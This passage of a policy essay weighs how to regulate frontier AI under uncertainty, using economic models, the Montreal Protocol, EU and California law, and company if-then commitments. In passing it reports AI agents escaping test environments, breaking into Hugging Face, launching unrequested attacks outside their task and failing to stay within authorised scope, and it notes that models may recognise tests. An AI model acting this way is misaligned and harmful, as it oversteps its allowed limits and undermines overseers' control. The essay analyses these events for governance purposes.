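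The resemblance to the tobacco industry's demands for more evidence proves little by itself, because honest people ask for evidence too. Tobacco is also a poor comparison because the industry was disputing evidence that existed. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

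Climate change is a closer match. In 1990 scientists understood how greenhouse gases trap heat, but the United Nations' climate panel said it would probably take a decade or more to detect the extra warming unequivocally. A government that insisted on detection before acting would have lost those years. But Casper and colleagues chose both examples knowing how they turned out. A fuller list would include warnings that did not come true, such as the one about self-replicating nanomachines.

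Their proposal doesn't depend on the history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the package is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

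They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after its release, and records of computing power. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since adopted rules on several of them.

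Casper and colleagues particularly want companies to be required to keep written records. Lawyers often advise firms not to record dangers in emails, because an opponent can use the emails in court. In a 1981 case about a car's fuel tank, Ford's own internal documents helped the other side. A company that looks for risks and records them can therefore be worse off than one that doesn't look. If every developer had to keep the same records, none could gain an advantage by leaving risks unrecorded.

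The attack on Hugging Face supports this part of their argument. The public knows in detail why the agents attacked largely because OpenAI chose to let outsiders investigate, on terms it set, but another company might have refused to let them.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the downsides. They say that if a registration threshold catches the wrong companies, the harm is some unnecessary paperwork. That is true of registration, but an independent assessment may require a company to give outsiders access to a secret model, which creates a security risk. They also point out that leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures on the list, but this doesn't reduce the burden on a smaller firm that hasn't.

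A larger limitation is that most process rules can't by themselves stop a company from running a dangerous model. If a company reports that its model has learned to escape from its test environment, someone still has to decide whether the company may keep running the model.

### The case for evidence first

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), as quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argue that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They want researchers to classify the risks and possible policies, then plan which responses would suit different conditions in society.

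They also want research on marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to what people can already do. If a chatbot gives someone instructions that are in every university library, its marginal risk may be close to zero. Restricting the chatbot would then impose a burden without reducing the danger. This is a good reason to ask for evidence before imposing restrictions.

Casper and colleagues reply that these goals are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. They add that five of the article's 17 writers, including a vice president at Meta, had links to AI or technology companies that it didn't disclose. The article later gained a note that several writers had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them. These links are a reason to check the argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

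The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-writers demand strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and they call for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. California's actions fit both positions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in 2024, saying policy had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed a law that mostly requires companies to disclose information.

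People still disagree about how much evidence a substantive restriction needs. Like "speculative", "a high evidentiary standard" could mean several things. If it means an observed catastrophe, no restriction could prevent the first one. Researchers could meet the standard while the worst harm is still only a prediction if it means a tested mechanism, as with ozone.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, but see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures.

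"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from building products with them and from people changing their habits to use those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but the paper predicts that the other two stages will take decades. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around electric motors.

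Safety concerns slow adoption further in risky fields. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions were partly based on the doctor's own diagnosis.

If most harm arises when people use AI, and use spreads slowly, governments will have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy, for example by paying for research on how criminals actually use AI and by monitoring failures. They also recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage if a catastrophe happens. One example is controls on dangerous biological materials, which work against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

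"AI as Normal Technology" rejects what it calls nonproliferation, the use of licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit who can have powerful AI. Knowledge of how to train models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. If everyone depended on a few approved models, a single flaw would affect everyone, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

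Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the two camps to agree, and they doubt that a compromise would work. Releasing models openly would help defenders and limit the power of large companies, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Licensing would have the opposite effects. They advise policymakers to prefer measures that at least do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Reporting rules and whistleblower protections meet this standard, and Casper and colleagues also want them.

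But Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice seems to fail their own test, because once people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can take them all back, so it may be too late to change course.

### How the view has held up in 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that their framework holds unless a break of that kind occurs. He told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that he still expects the main effects to take decades, though he calls threats to humanity a valid subject for research.

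When Anthropic reported in September that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development, Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He pointed to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. These companies still need engineers, they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their customers are better off. He expects the same of AI research, with people doing the parts that nobody can specify as a task.

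He thinks it is good that people remain a bottleneck, because it gives them chances to oversee the work. A closed loop, in which AI improves itself without them, could remove those chances. He wrote that this loop is arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. Although he opposes drastic measures, such a rule would restrict what a company does inside its own laboratory before anyone has observed the harm.

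The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into the framework. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise from deploying it rather than developing it. But the agents in the attack came mainly from an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. A defender of the framework could reply that a model with a route to the internet is already deployed in the relevant sense.

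The guide also claims that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard, even if its aims are wrong. OpenAI's account partly supports this, because the company already had monitoring software that it says would have given early warning of the break-in. But it wasn't running the software on those tests. Companies may neglect control even if it is easy, which is a reason for rules about internal testing.

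### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions that can't be undone, using the example of whether to build on wilderness. A government that preserves the land can still build if it later learns that development would be more useful, but it can't restore the wilderness if it builds and then learns that the wilderness was more valuable. So the expected benefits of building should exceed those of preservation by some margin, because building also prevents the government from acting on what it learns later. This is true even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

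People sometimes cite the value of waiting as a reason to delay regulation, but whether it supports delay depends on which choice is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so the argument favours delaying publication. Passing a law is usually easier to undo. Failing to pass one may also be reversible if a warning comes before the harm, but may not be if the harm comes first.

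An invented example shows how much the warning matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system will cause harm worth 200. A rule that costs 10 would prevent the harm completely. If the government waits, and the danger is real, a warning comes in time with probability *q*, and the government then passes the rule. Otherwise the harm occurs. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.1 × (10*q* + 200(1 − *q*)) = 20 − 19*q*

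The government loses 10 by acting now, which is less than the expected loss from waiting if *q*, the probability of a timely warning, is below about 0.53. If *q* is higher, the government should wait, because there is a 90% chance that it will never need the rule.

Now suppose the government can withdraw the rule if the danger turns out not to be real, so that the rule costs 4 in total instead of 10. The expected cost of acting now falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

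| Chance of a timely warning | Cost of waiting | Cost of a permanent rule now | Cost of a withdrawable rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.4 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 8.6 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 10 | 4.6 |

A government with an 80% chance of a timely warning should therefore reject the permanent rule but accept the one that can be withdrawn, although the case for accepting it is narrow.

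This assumes that the government withdraws the rule if it proves unnecessary. It might not, because officials and companies get used to rules, and some companies profit from them. Let *r* be the chance that the government withdraws an unnecessary rule. Acting now then costs 10 − 5.4*r*. This is cheaper than waiting only if *r* is above about 96% when *q* is 0.8, or above 26% when *q* is 0.6. Entrenchment is therefore a serious objection to early measures when warnings are likely, but a fairly weak one when they aren't.

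Casper and colleagues' proposal also makes sense in these terms. Suppose *q* is 0.5, so waiting costs 10.5. If a reporting duty that costs 0.5 raises *q* to 0.8, the total falls by about half, to 5.3, even though the duty prevents no harm directly.

Nobody knows what *q* is for AGI, and it surely differs between harms. Fraud builds up through many small cases, so police and banks are likely to notice it in time to respond. People who expect a series of smaller failures before any lasting loss of control will think *q* is high for that harm, and the incidents of July 2026 are evidence for this view. People who expect a capable system to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it will think *q* is low.

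A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it. Legislatures are slower than companies. The European Union adopted its AI Act about three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have built more detailed models of the same decision. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector switch when:

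α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains now. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. Here μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the value of the old technology's lost output, plus the damage δ that the new one would go on causing beyond its benefits. The discount rate ρ sets how much less future amounts count, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are how fast the two technologies improve.

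As years pass without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that there won't be one. In the paper's example, the planner starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, expects a disaster after about 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, only about 3% of sectors switch in the first 20 years under the paper's formula, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

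Acemoglu and Lensman find that, surprisingly, faster growth in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years in their model. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters. The result holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's benefits; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

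They also find that unregulated companies will adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy is to ban the technology only where it could do the most harm, and lift the ban once the risk looks low enough.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Gans divides time into two periods and assumes that people find out whether AI is harmful by using it. If more of the economy adopts AI in the first period, people are more likely to discover any harm before the second.

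Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 40. Over one period it isn't worth adopting, because 10 − 0.3 × 40 is −2. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they learn whether it is harmful. In the second period they stop if it is and gain 10 if it isn't, which is worth 7 on average. The expected total is 5, so adopting it is worthwhile. Ignoring discounting, a planner who can't learn should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%, while one who learns from use should adopt it if the chance is below 40%. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in the journal Economic Policy, says this reverses the precautionary argument.

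The benefit is smaller if nobody can stop using AI once they have started. The planner should then not adopt AI at all if the chance of harm is 30%, but at 26% should begin with a little under half of full adoption and expand if no harm appears. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists more willing to experiment. He also suggests paying for research into alternative kinds of AI, so that people can switch if the dominant kind proves harmful.

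The two models differ in how they assume people learn about the technology's danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of danger arrives with time, however few sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that evidence comes from use. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption for simplicity, and that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk.

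### Which kind of learning suits AGI

Gans's assumption works well for the harms he has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Researchers can't learn in a laboratory how millions of students will change their habits when a chatbot can write their essays. But his argument depends on a second period in which people can use what they learned in the first, and there is no such period if the first clear sign of danger is a lasting loss of control.

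Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that the planner grows more confident each year even if no sector has adopted the technology. But people learn very little about AGI just by waiting. If nobody built or tested more capable systems for ten years, the lack of a disaster would be no evidence that such systems are safe.

People learned about AI agents in July 2026 by building and testing them before release. Delaying a model's release lets this learning continue, while a ban on training more capable models would end much of it. But the testing itself caused the harm, so more testing is safe only if companies isolate and monitor it better than they did. Gans adds that laboratory results are useful when laboratory conditions match those outside, which is less likely when models can recognise a test.

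A government that delays AI to learn about its risks has to arrange for someone to study them. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under the proposal, AI companies and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Without that work, the pause would have postponed the risk but taught people little about it.

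## How rules can be written to be revised

Legislators can change any law, but a rule that nobody has to review tends to stay as it is until a disaster or a change of government. A legislature that expects to learn more about AI can arrange in advance for somebody to gather evidence and use it to revise the rule. Policy researchers call this planned adaptation.

### The parts of a revisable rule

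Suppose a law requires AI companies to isolate the computers on which they test a model's hacking skills, but nobody knows how strict the isolation has to be. Legislators could start with a moderate requirement and add six things to it:

1. A measure to watch. Companies might have to report every case in which an agent gets out of its test environment.
2. A trigger, which is an observation that sets off a change. It could be a single case in which an agent enters another organisation's computers.
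3. A prepared response. After such a case, companies might have to run these tests on machines with no physical link to the internet. Officials can act within days if they have already worked out what to do.
4. Someone with the power to amend the rule, such as an agency that can change the isolation requirements without a new statute.
5. A review date, on which the agency has to reconsider the rule even if nothing has set off the trigger, because the danger may take a form that nobody listed.
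6. A default, which settles what happens if the agency misses the date or can't reach a decision.

The default, meaning what happens to a rule if the agency fails to act, determines who gains from delay. If the rule lapses, companies that dislike it can end it by prolonging the officials' debate. If it stays in force or becomes stricter, those companies have a reason to help finish the review.

### The Montreal Protocol

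When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had found the hole in the ozone layer but had not yet shown that CFCs caused it. The treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA concluded that chlorine from human activity was the main cause of the hole. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to stop using these CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

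They could move this fast because the treaty includes a procedure for changing its limits. All six parts appear in the consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

| Part | In the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|
| Measure | Each country's yearly production, imports and exports of every listed substance |
| Trigger | An assessment of the limits, for which panels of experts report on the science, technology and economics |
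| Prepared response | New sizes and dates for the cuts, or a new figure for how much ozone a substance destroys |
| Power to amend | The member governments, by consensus or, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries |
| Review date | 1990, then at least every four years |
| Default | The existing schedule of cuts continues |

The trigger for revision is the loosest part, because no particular finding requires governments to tighten the limits. The voting rule is unusually strong for a treaty, because a decision to adjust the cuts binds every member, even those that voted against it. The decision normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

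Governments can also add new substances, but this takes longer because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators. These gases don't destroy ozone, but they trap a lot of heat. The United States did not ratify that change until 2022. Governments can therefore respond faster to new evidence about a listed substance than to the discovery that an unlisted one is dangerous. Similarly, extending an AI law from single models to networks of agents would probably take longer than changing a compute threshold.

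By 2018, governments had adjusted the Montreal Protocol's limits seven times and amended the treaty five times. But they had some advantages that AI regulators lack. Officials can count CFCs in tonnes, and chemists had estimated how much ozone each gas destroys. Nobody has a comparable figure for the danger of an AI model. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so some of them could profit from a stricter schedule.

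### How rare planned adaptation was in 2010

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, surveyed American regulation for programmes that worked in a similar way. They counted a programme only if officials had committed in advance to re-examine a policy and had made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the purpose. They listed 32 federal initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation.

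Only five of the 32 programmes met the definition. McCray and his colleagues dropped more than half because they could not confirm that officials had carried out the programmes, or because the changes were minor. Six of the dropped programmes were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes had only one of the two elements. The highway safety agency, for example, studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change. Elsewhere, officials changed or scrapped rules without trying to find out how well the rules had worked.

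The search was informal and covered one country, so five out of 32 isn't a reliable estimate of how common planned adaptation was. But every president from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton had told agencies to review their existing rules, and the results were hard to find, so instructing agencies to review their rules is evidently not enough.

The best example is the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on air pollution. A 1977 law requires the agency to review each limit every five years. Its researchers summarise the evidence, an outside committee of scientists checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, the reviews have changed both the limits and how the agency measures pollution. Officials first measured soot and dust by the total amount in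 the air. When studies showed that small particles did more harm, they switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. Legislators may likewise have to replace compute as the measure, as well as change the thresholds.

Congress also paid for ten years of research on the questions that would come up in the later reviews. McCray and colleagues think that prompting such research is one of the main benefits of planned adaptation. A scheduled review creates a demand for evidence about whether a rule was right, which researchers have little reason to study if everyone regards the rule as permanent.

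They also found that agencies rarely volunteer for planned adaptation. In the major programmes, outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed it. Agencies have understandable reasons to resist. It is harder to make companies obey a rule that may soon change, and reopening an old decision costs money and can look like weakness. Legislators who want an AI regulator to revise its rules will therefore probably have to require revision by law and fund it.

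### Adaptive policy pathways

Planners can also work out a sequence of measures in advance. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for doing this under deep uncertainty. A planner commits to some actions now and prepares a framework for choosing later ones.

Suppose a coastal town can raise its sea wall, build a barrier across the river mouth or move people inland. A higher wall will protect the town until the sea has risen by half a metre, after which the town will need one of the other measures. The planners map the measures and the points where the town can change from one to another. The town raises the wall now, keeps the land for the barrier free and measures the sea level every year. It can then start building the barrier early enough to finish before the wall becomes too low, without having to predict whether that will be in 2050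 or 2090.

The trigger has to come before the danger by at least the time the response takes. If a measure doubles every *d* months, becomes dangerous at level *T*, and officials need *L* months to respond, they should set the trigger no higher than:

*T* × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

Legislators might decide, for instance, that AI agents will need new restrictions once they can complete month-long tasks, which take a person about 160 working hours. If it takes a year to put the restrictions in place, and the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, that length will double three times during the year. The trigger for starting work on the restrictions should then be 160 ÷ 8, or 20 hours. If the length doubles every seven months, the trigger can be about 49 hours. If the restrictions need a new statute that takes three years, and the length doubles every four months, the trigger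 should be about 19 minutes. Agents could already do tasks of that length fairly reliably in 2025.

This calculation is a good reason to prepare the response early, but it is less dependable for AI than for the sea, because a new training method can improve a model suddenly, while water levels rarely jump. The 20-hour trigger would also be above 16 hours, the point at which METR's tests become unreliable.

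### Revising the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains several parts of a revisable rule, although they don't fit together very well. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. Article 97 gives the Commission this power for five years from August 2024, a power that renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) wrongly criticised the Act for having no way to update the threshold.

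The European Commission had not changed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as of 27 July 2026, according to its *Article 51* page. It is hard to say whether the Commission is late, because the article sets no deadline for a decision. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators, but the article doesn't clearly let it stop using computation as a measure.

The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that a particular model poses systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. It could use this power for a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was much more capable than expected for the amount of computation used to train it.

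The Act's general review dates are too far apart for frontier models. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, the Commission checks every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The first report on the Act as a whole is due by August 2029, with another every four years. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 12 times between reports, for example from one hour to about two working years. The trend may well not last that long, but a review system shouldn't rely on it stopping.

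### The delay of the high-risk duties

The EU made its largest revision of the Act so far through ordinary legislation. Companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, were due to face detailed requirements from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), consultations found that the technical standards were missing and that governments were late in appointing authorities to enforce the rules.

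In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, and in any case by 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the Council and the Parliament both rejected the conditional date and chose fixed ones. They kept the proposal's two final deadlines as the fixed dates.

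Their choice was reasonable. With a conditional date, companies would not have known when to be ready. Companies also help write technical standards, so any company that wanted a later start would have had a reason to work slowly. The Council of the EU (2026) justifies the delay by citing the missing standards and the extra cost of complying without them, and it tells the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. But if the standards are late again, the Union will have the same problem in 2027.

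### California's yearly review

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires more frequent reviews. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. Because the department reviews definitions and not just numerical thresholds, it could recommend a different measure, as Bommasani and colleagues advised. The state's emergency office must also begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents that companies report, which should give the department some evidence.

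But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a bill to make them. A recommendation in January 2027 might become law that autumn and take effect in January 2028. By then, more efficient training could have made the new definitions outdated. If the legislature does nothing, the old definitions stay in force, which is a safe default.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and researcher, described another kind of adaptive rule in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.) A developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. In one of his examples, a developer whose model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass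 destruction would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get such help from it.

Sceptics and people who fear AGI can both accept if-then commitments without agreeing on how likely the capability is. Someone who thinks no model will ever have it expects the promise to require little more than testing, while someone who expects it soon gets a safeguard that developers have prepared in advance. These commitments are therefore a good answer to the claim that uncertainty forces rules to be vague, because a developer can specify exactly what it will do without knowing whether or when it will have to do it.

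Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends similar rules for government bodies that use AI. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter limits on access, independent review or suspension, and officials would review the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier says he hasn't tested this. AI companies have tested if-then commitments, and in 2026 two of them had to decide whether to keep theirs.

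### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general instruction. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it also promised safeguards during development, and said it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

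On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

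OpenAI seems to reason that the public can benefit from the model's other abilities if the dangerous ones stay restricted. Medical regulators have considered something similar. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing, in which a regulator approves a drug earlier but only for some patients, watches how they do, and then revises the licence. The important difference is that a drug company, unlike OpenAI, doesn't approve its own product.

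Because of the commitment, OpenAI announced an alarming result about its own product, delayed some work and withheld a capability that customers would have paid for. But OpenAI also wrote the definition of Critical, ran the process for deciding whether Astra met it, and judged when the safeguards were good enough. An outsider can't easily tell whether the August controls satisfied the promise to halt or OpenAI interpreted it loosely.

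Critics had already accused OpenAI of doing the latter with another model. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model's acting on its own, and that OpenAI had broken California's law by leaving them out. OpenAI replied, Fortune reported, that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Whoever is right, the dispute was possible because the framework didn't make clear which safeguards a High rating required.

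Later results also suggest that OpenAI's measure was too narrow. Its cyber levels are based on what a model can do, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found an early version of Astra carrying out attacks that nobody had asked for. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed such an attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs don't show how the public version behaves, since it has the safeguards. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A trigger based only on hacking ability might miss this behaviour.

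### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known if-then commitment in 2023, when it pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that depends mainly on published safety plans and regular risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

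Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone. The company also said that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest security measures without government help.

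A company can consistently support a pause for everyone and refuse to pause alone. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build AGI first, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the careful company does and 5% if the careless one does. The overall risk is then 3.5%. If only the careful company pauses and its chance of being first falls to 10%, the overall risk rises to 4.7%. If both companies pause and use the time to halve their risks, it falls to 1.75%. This argument depends on the company really being more careful than its rivals, and every company has a motive to think that it is.

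Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it withdrew the pledge before outsiders could see whether the company would honour it. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for the risks. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

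Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause might achieve little, but that means the original promise was badly designed, since it ignored what competitors might do. The critics are right that the public can't rely on a commitment that a company can rewrite by itself. California's law still lets a large developer change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

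Companies paused some work in the summer of 2026 even without the old pledge. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused work several times. Most of these pauses followed incidents rather than test scores, which suggests that a trigger based on incidents may be easier to act on than one based on capability. But each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. A law that applied the same if-then rule to every developer would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, at least among companies the law covered.

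### When nobody can measure the trigger

A trigger is useless if nobody can tell whether its conditions have been met. Both companies had this difficulty, and it will get worse if models learn to recognise the available tests or become too capable for those tests to measure.

The best remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the response begins when a developer can no longer rule out the capability. A poor test then leads to more caution instead of less, and the developer has a reason to pay for a better one. Anthropic took this approach when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as did OpenAI when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability. Those safeguards were affordable. If the response were to stop training, companies would have a stronger incentive to claim that they had ruled out the capability, so an independent body should check the claim.

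A law can also use more than one trigger. Every civil aviation accident in the United States leads to an investigation, without any score having to cross a threshold first. An AI law could similarly require an investigation whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's systems. California's reporting duty is a step towards this, but no frontier AI law yet provides for an accident investigator like aviation's.

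### When amendment is slower than the technology

Legislators can give an agency the power to change details, as the EU did with its compute threshold. The Commission's inaction shows that the agency needs a deadline too. In McCray and colleagues' example of air pollution, lawsuits forced the Environmental Protection Agency to start several of its late reviews, which suggests that even a missed deadline is useful if outsiders can enforce it in court.

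Some numbers in a rule could change automatically. The United States has adjusted its income tax brackets for inflation since 1985 without a yearly vote. A compute threshold could change the same way, although no major AI law seems to have tried this. Legislators would first have to decide which models the threshold should cover. It would have to fall as training became more efficient to keep covering models of a given capability, but it would probably have to rise as companies built larger models if it were meant to cover only the most advanced ones.

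Reuel and Undheim warn that quick revisions may leave too little time for analysis, and suggest scheduling periods of careful study and public consultation between revisions. Emergency changes could take effect at once but expire after, say, six months unless the agency completed a full review.

### When revision only loosens the rule

Companies that pay to comply with a rule have more reason to take part in its reviews than members of the public who benefit slightly from it. Governments may also order reviews to cut costs. OMB Watch's *Federal Agencies Release Retrospective Review Plans* describes a 2011 White House memorandum that encouraged agencies to propose reforms that would "significantly reduce existing regulatory burdens" and asked them to estimate the savings. An official who followed the memorandum would be more likely to look for rules to weaken than for gaps to fill.

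Anthropic's new policy and the delay of the EU's high-risk duties were moves in this direction. But revision doesn't always favour industry. The EU law that delayed those duties also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission's original proposal did not include the bans. The Environmental Protection Agency's reviews have tightened some air pollution limits and relaxed others.

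Officials should need the same evidence to loosen a rule as to tighten it, and the existing rule should stay in force until they have produced that evidence. The Montreal Protocol works roughly like this. Its schedule of cuts continues if governments can't agree, and any country may adopt stricter limits of its own. A ratchet, which lets officials tighten a rule but never loosen it, would be a worse remedy. It would make early rules dangerous to adopt, because part of the case for acting early is that a government can withdraw a rule that proves unnecessary.

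### When the regulated companies control the evidence

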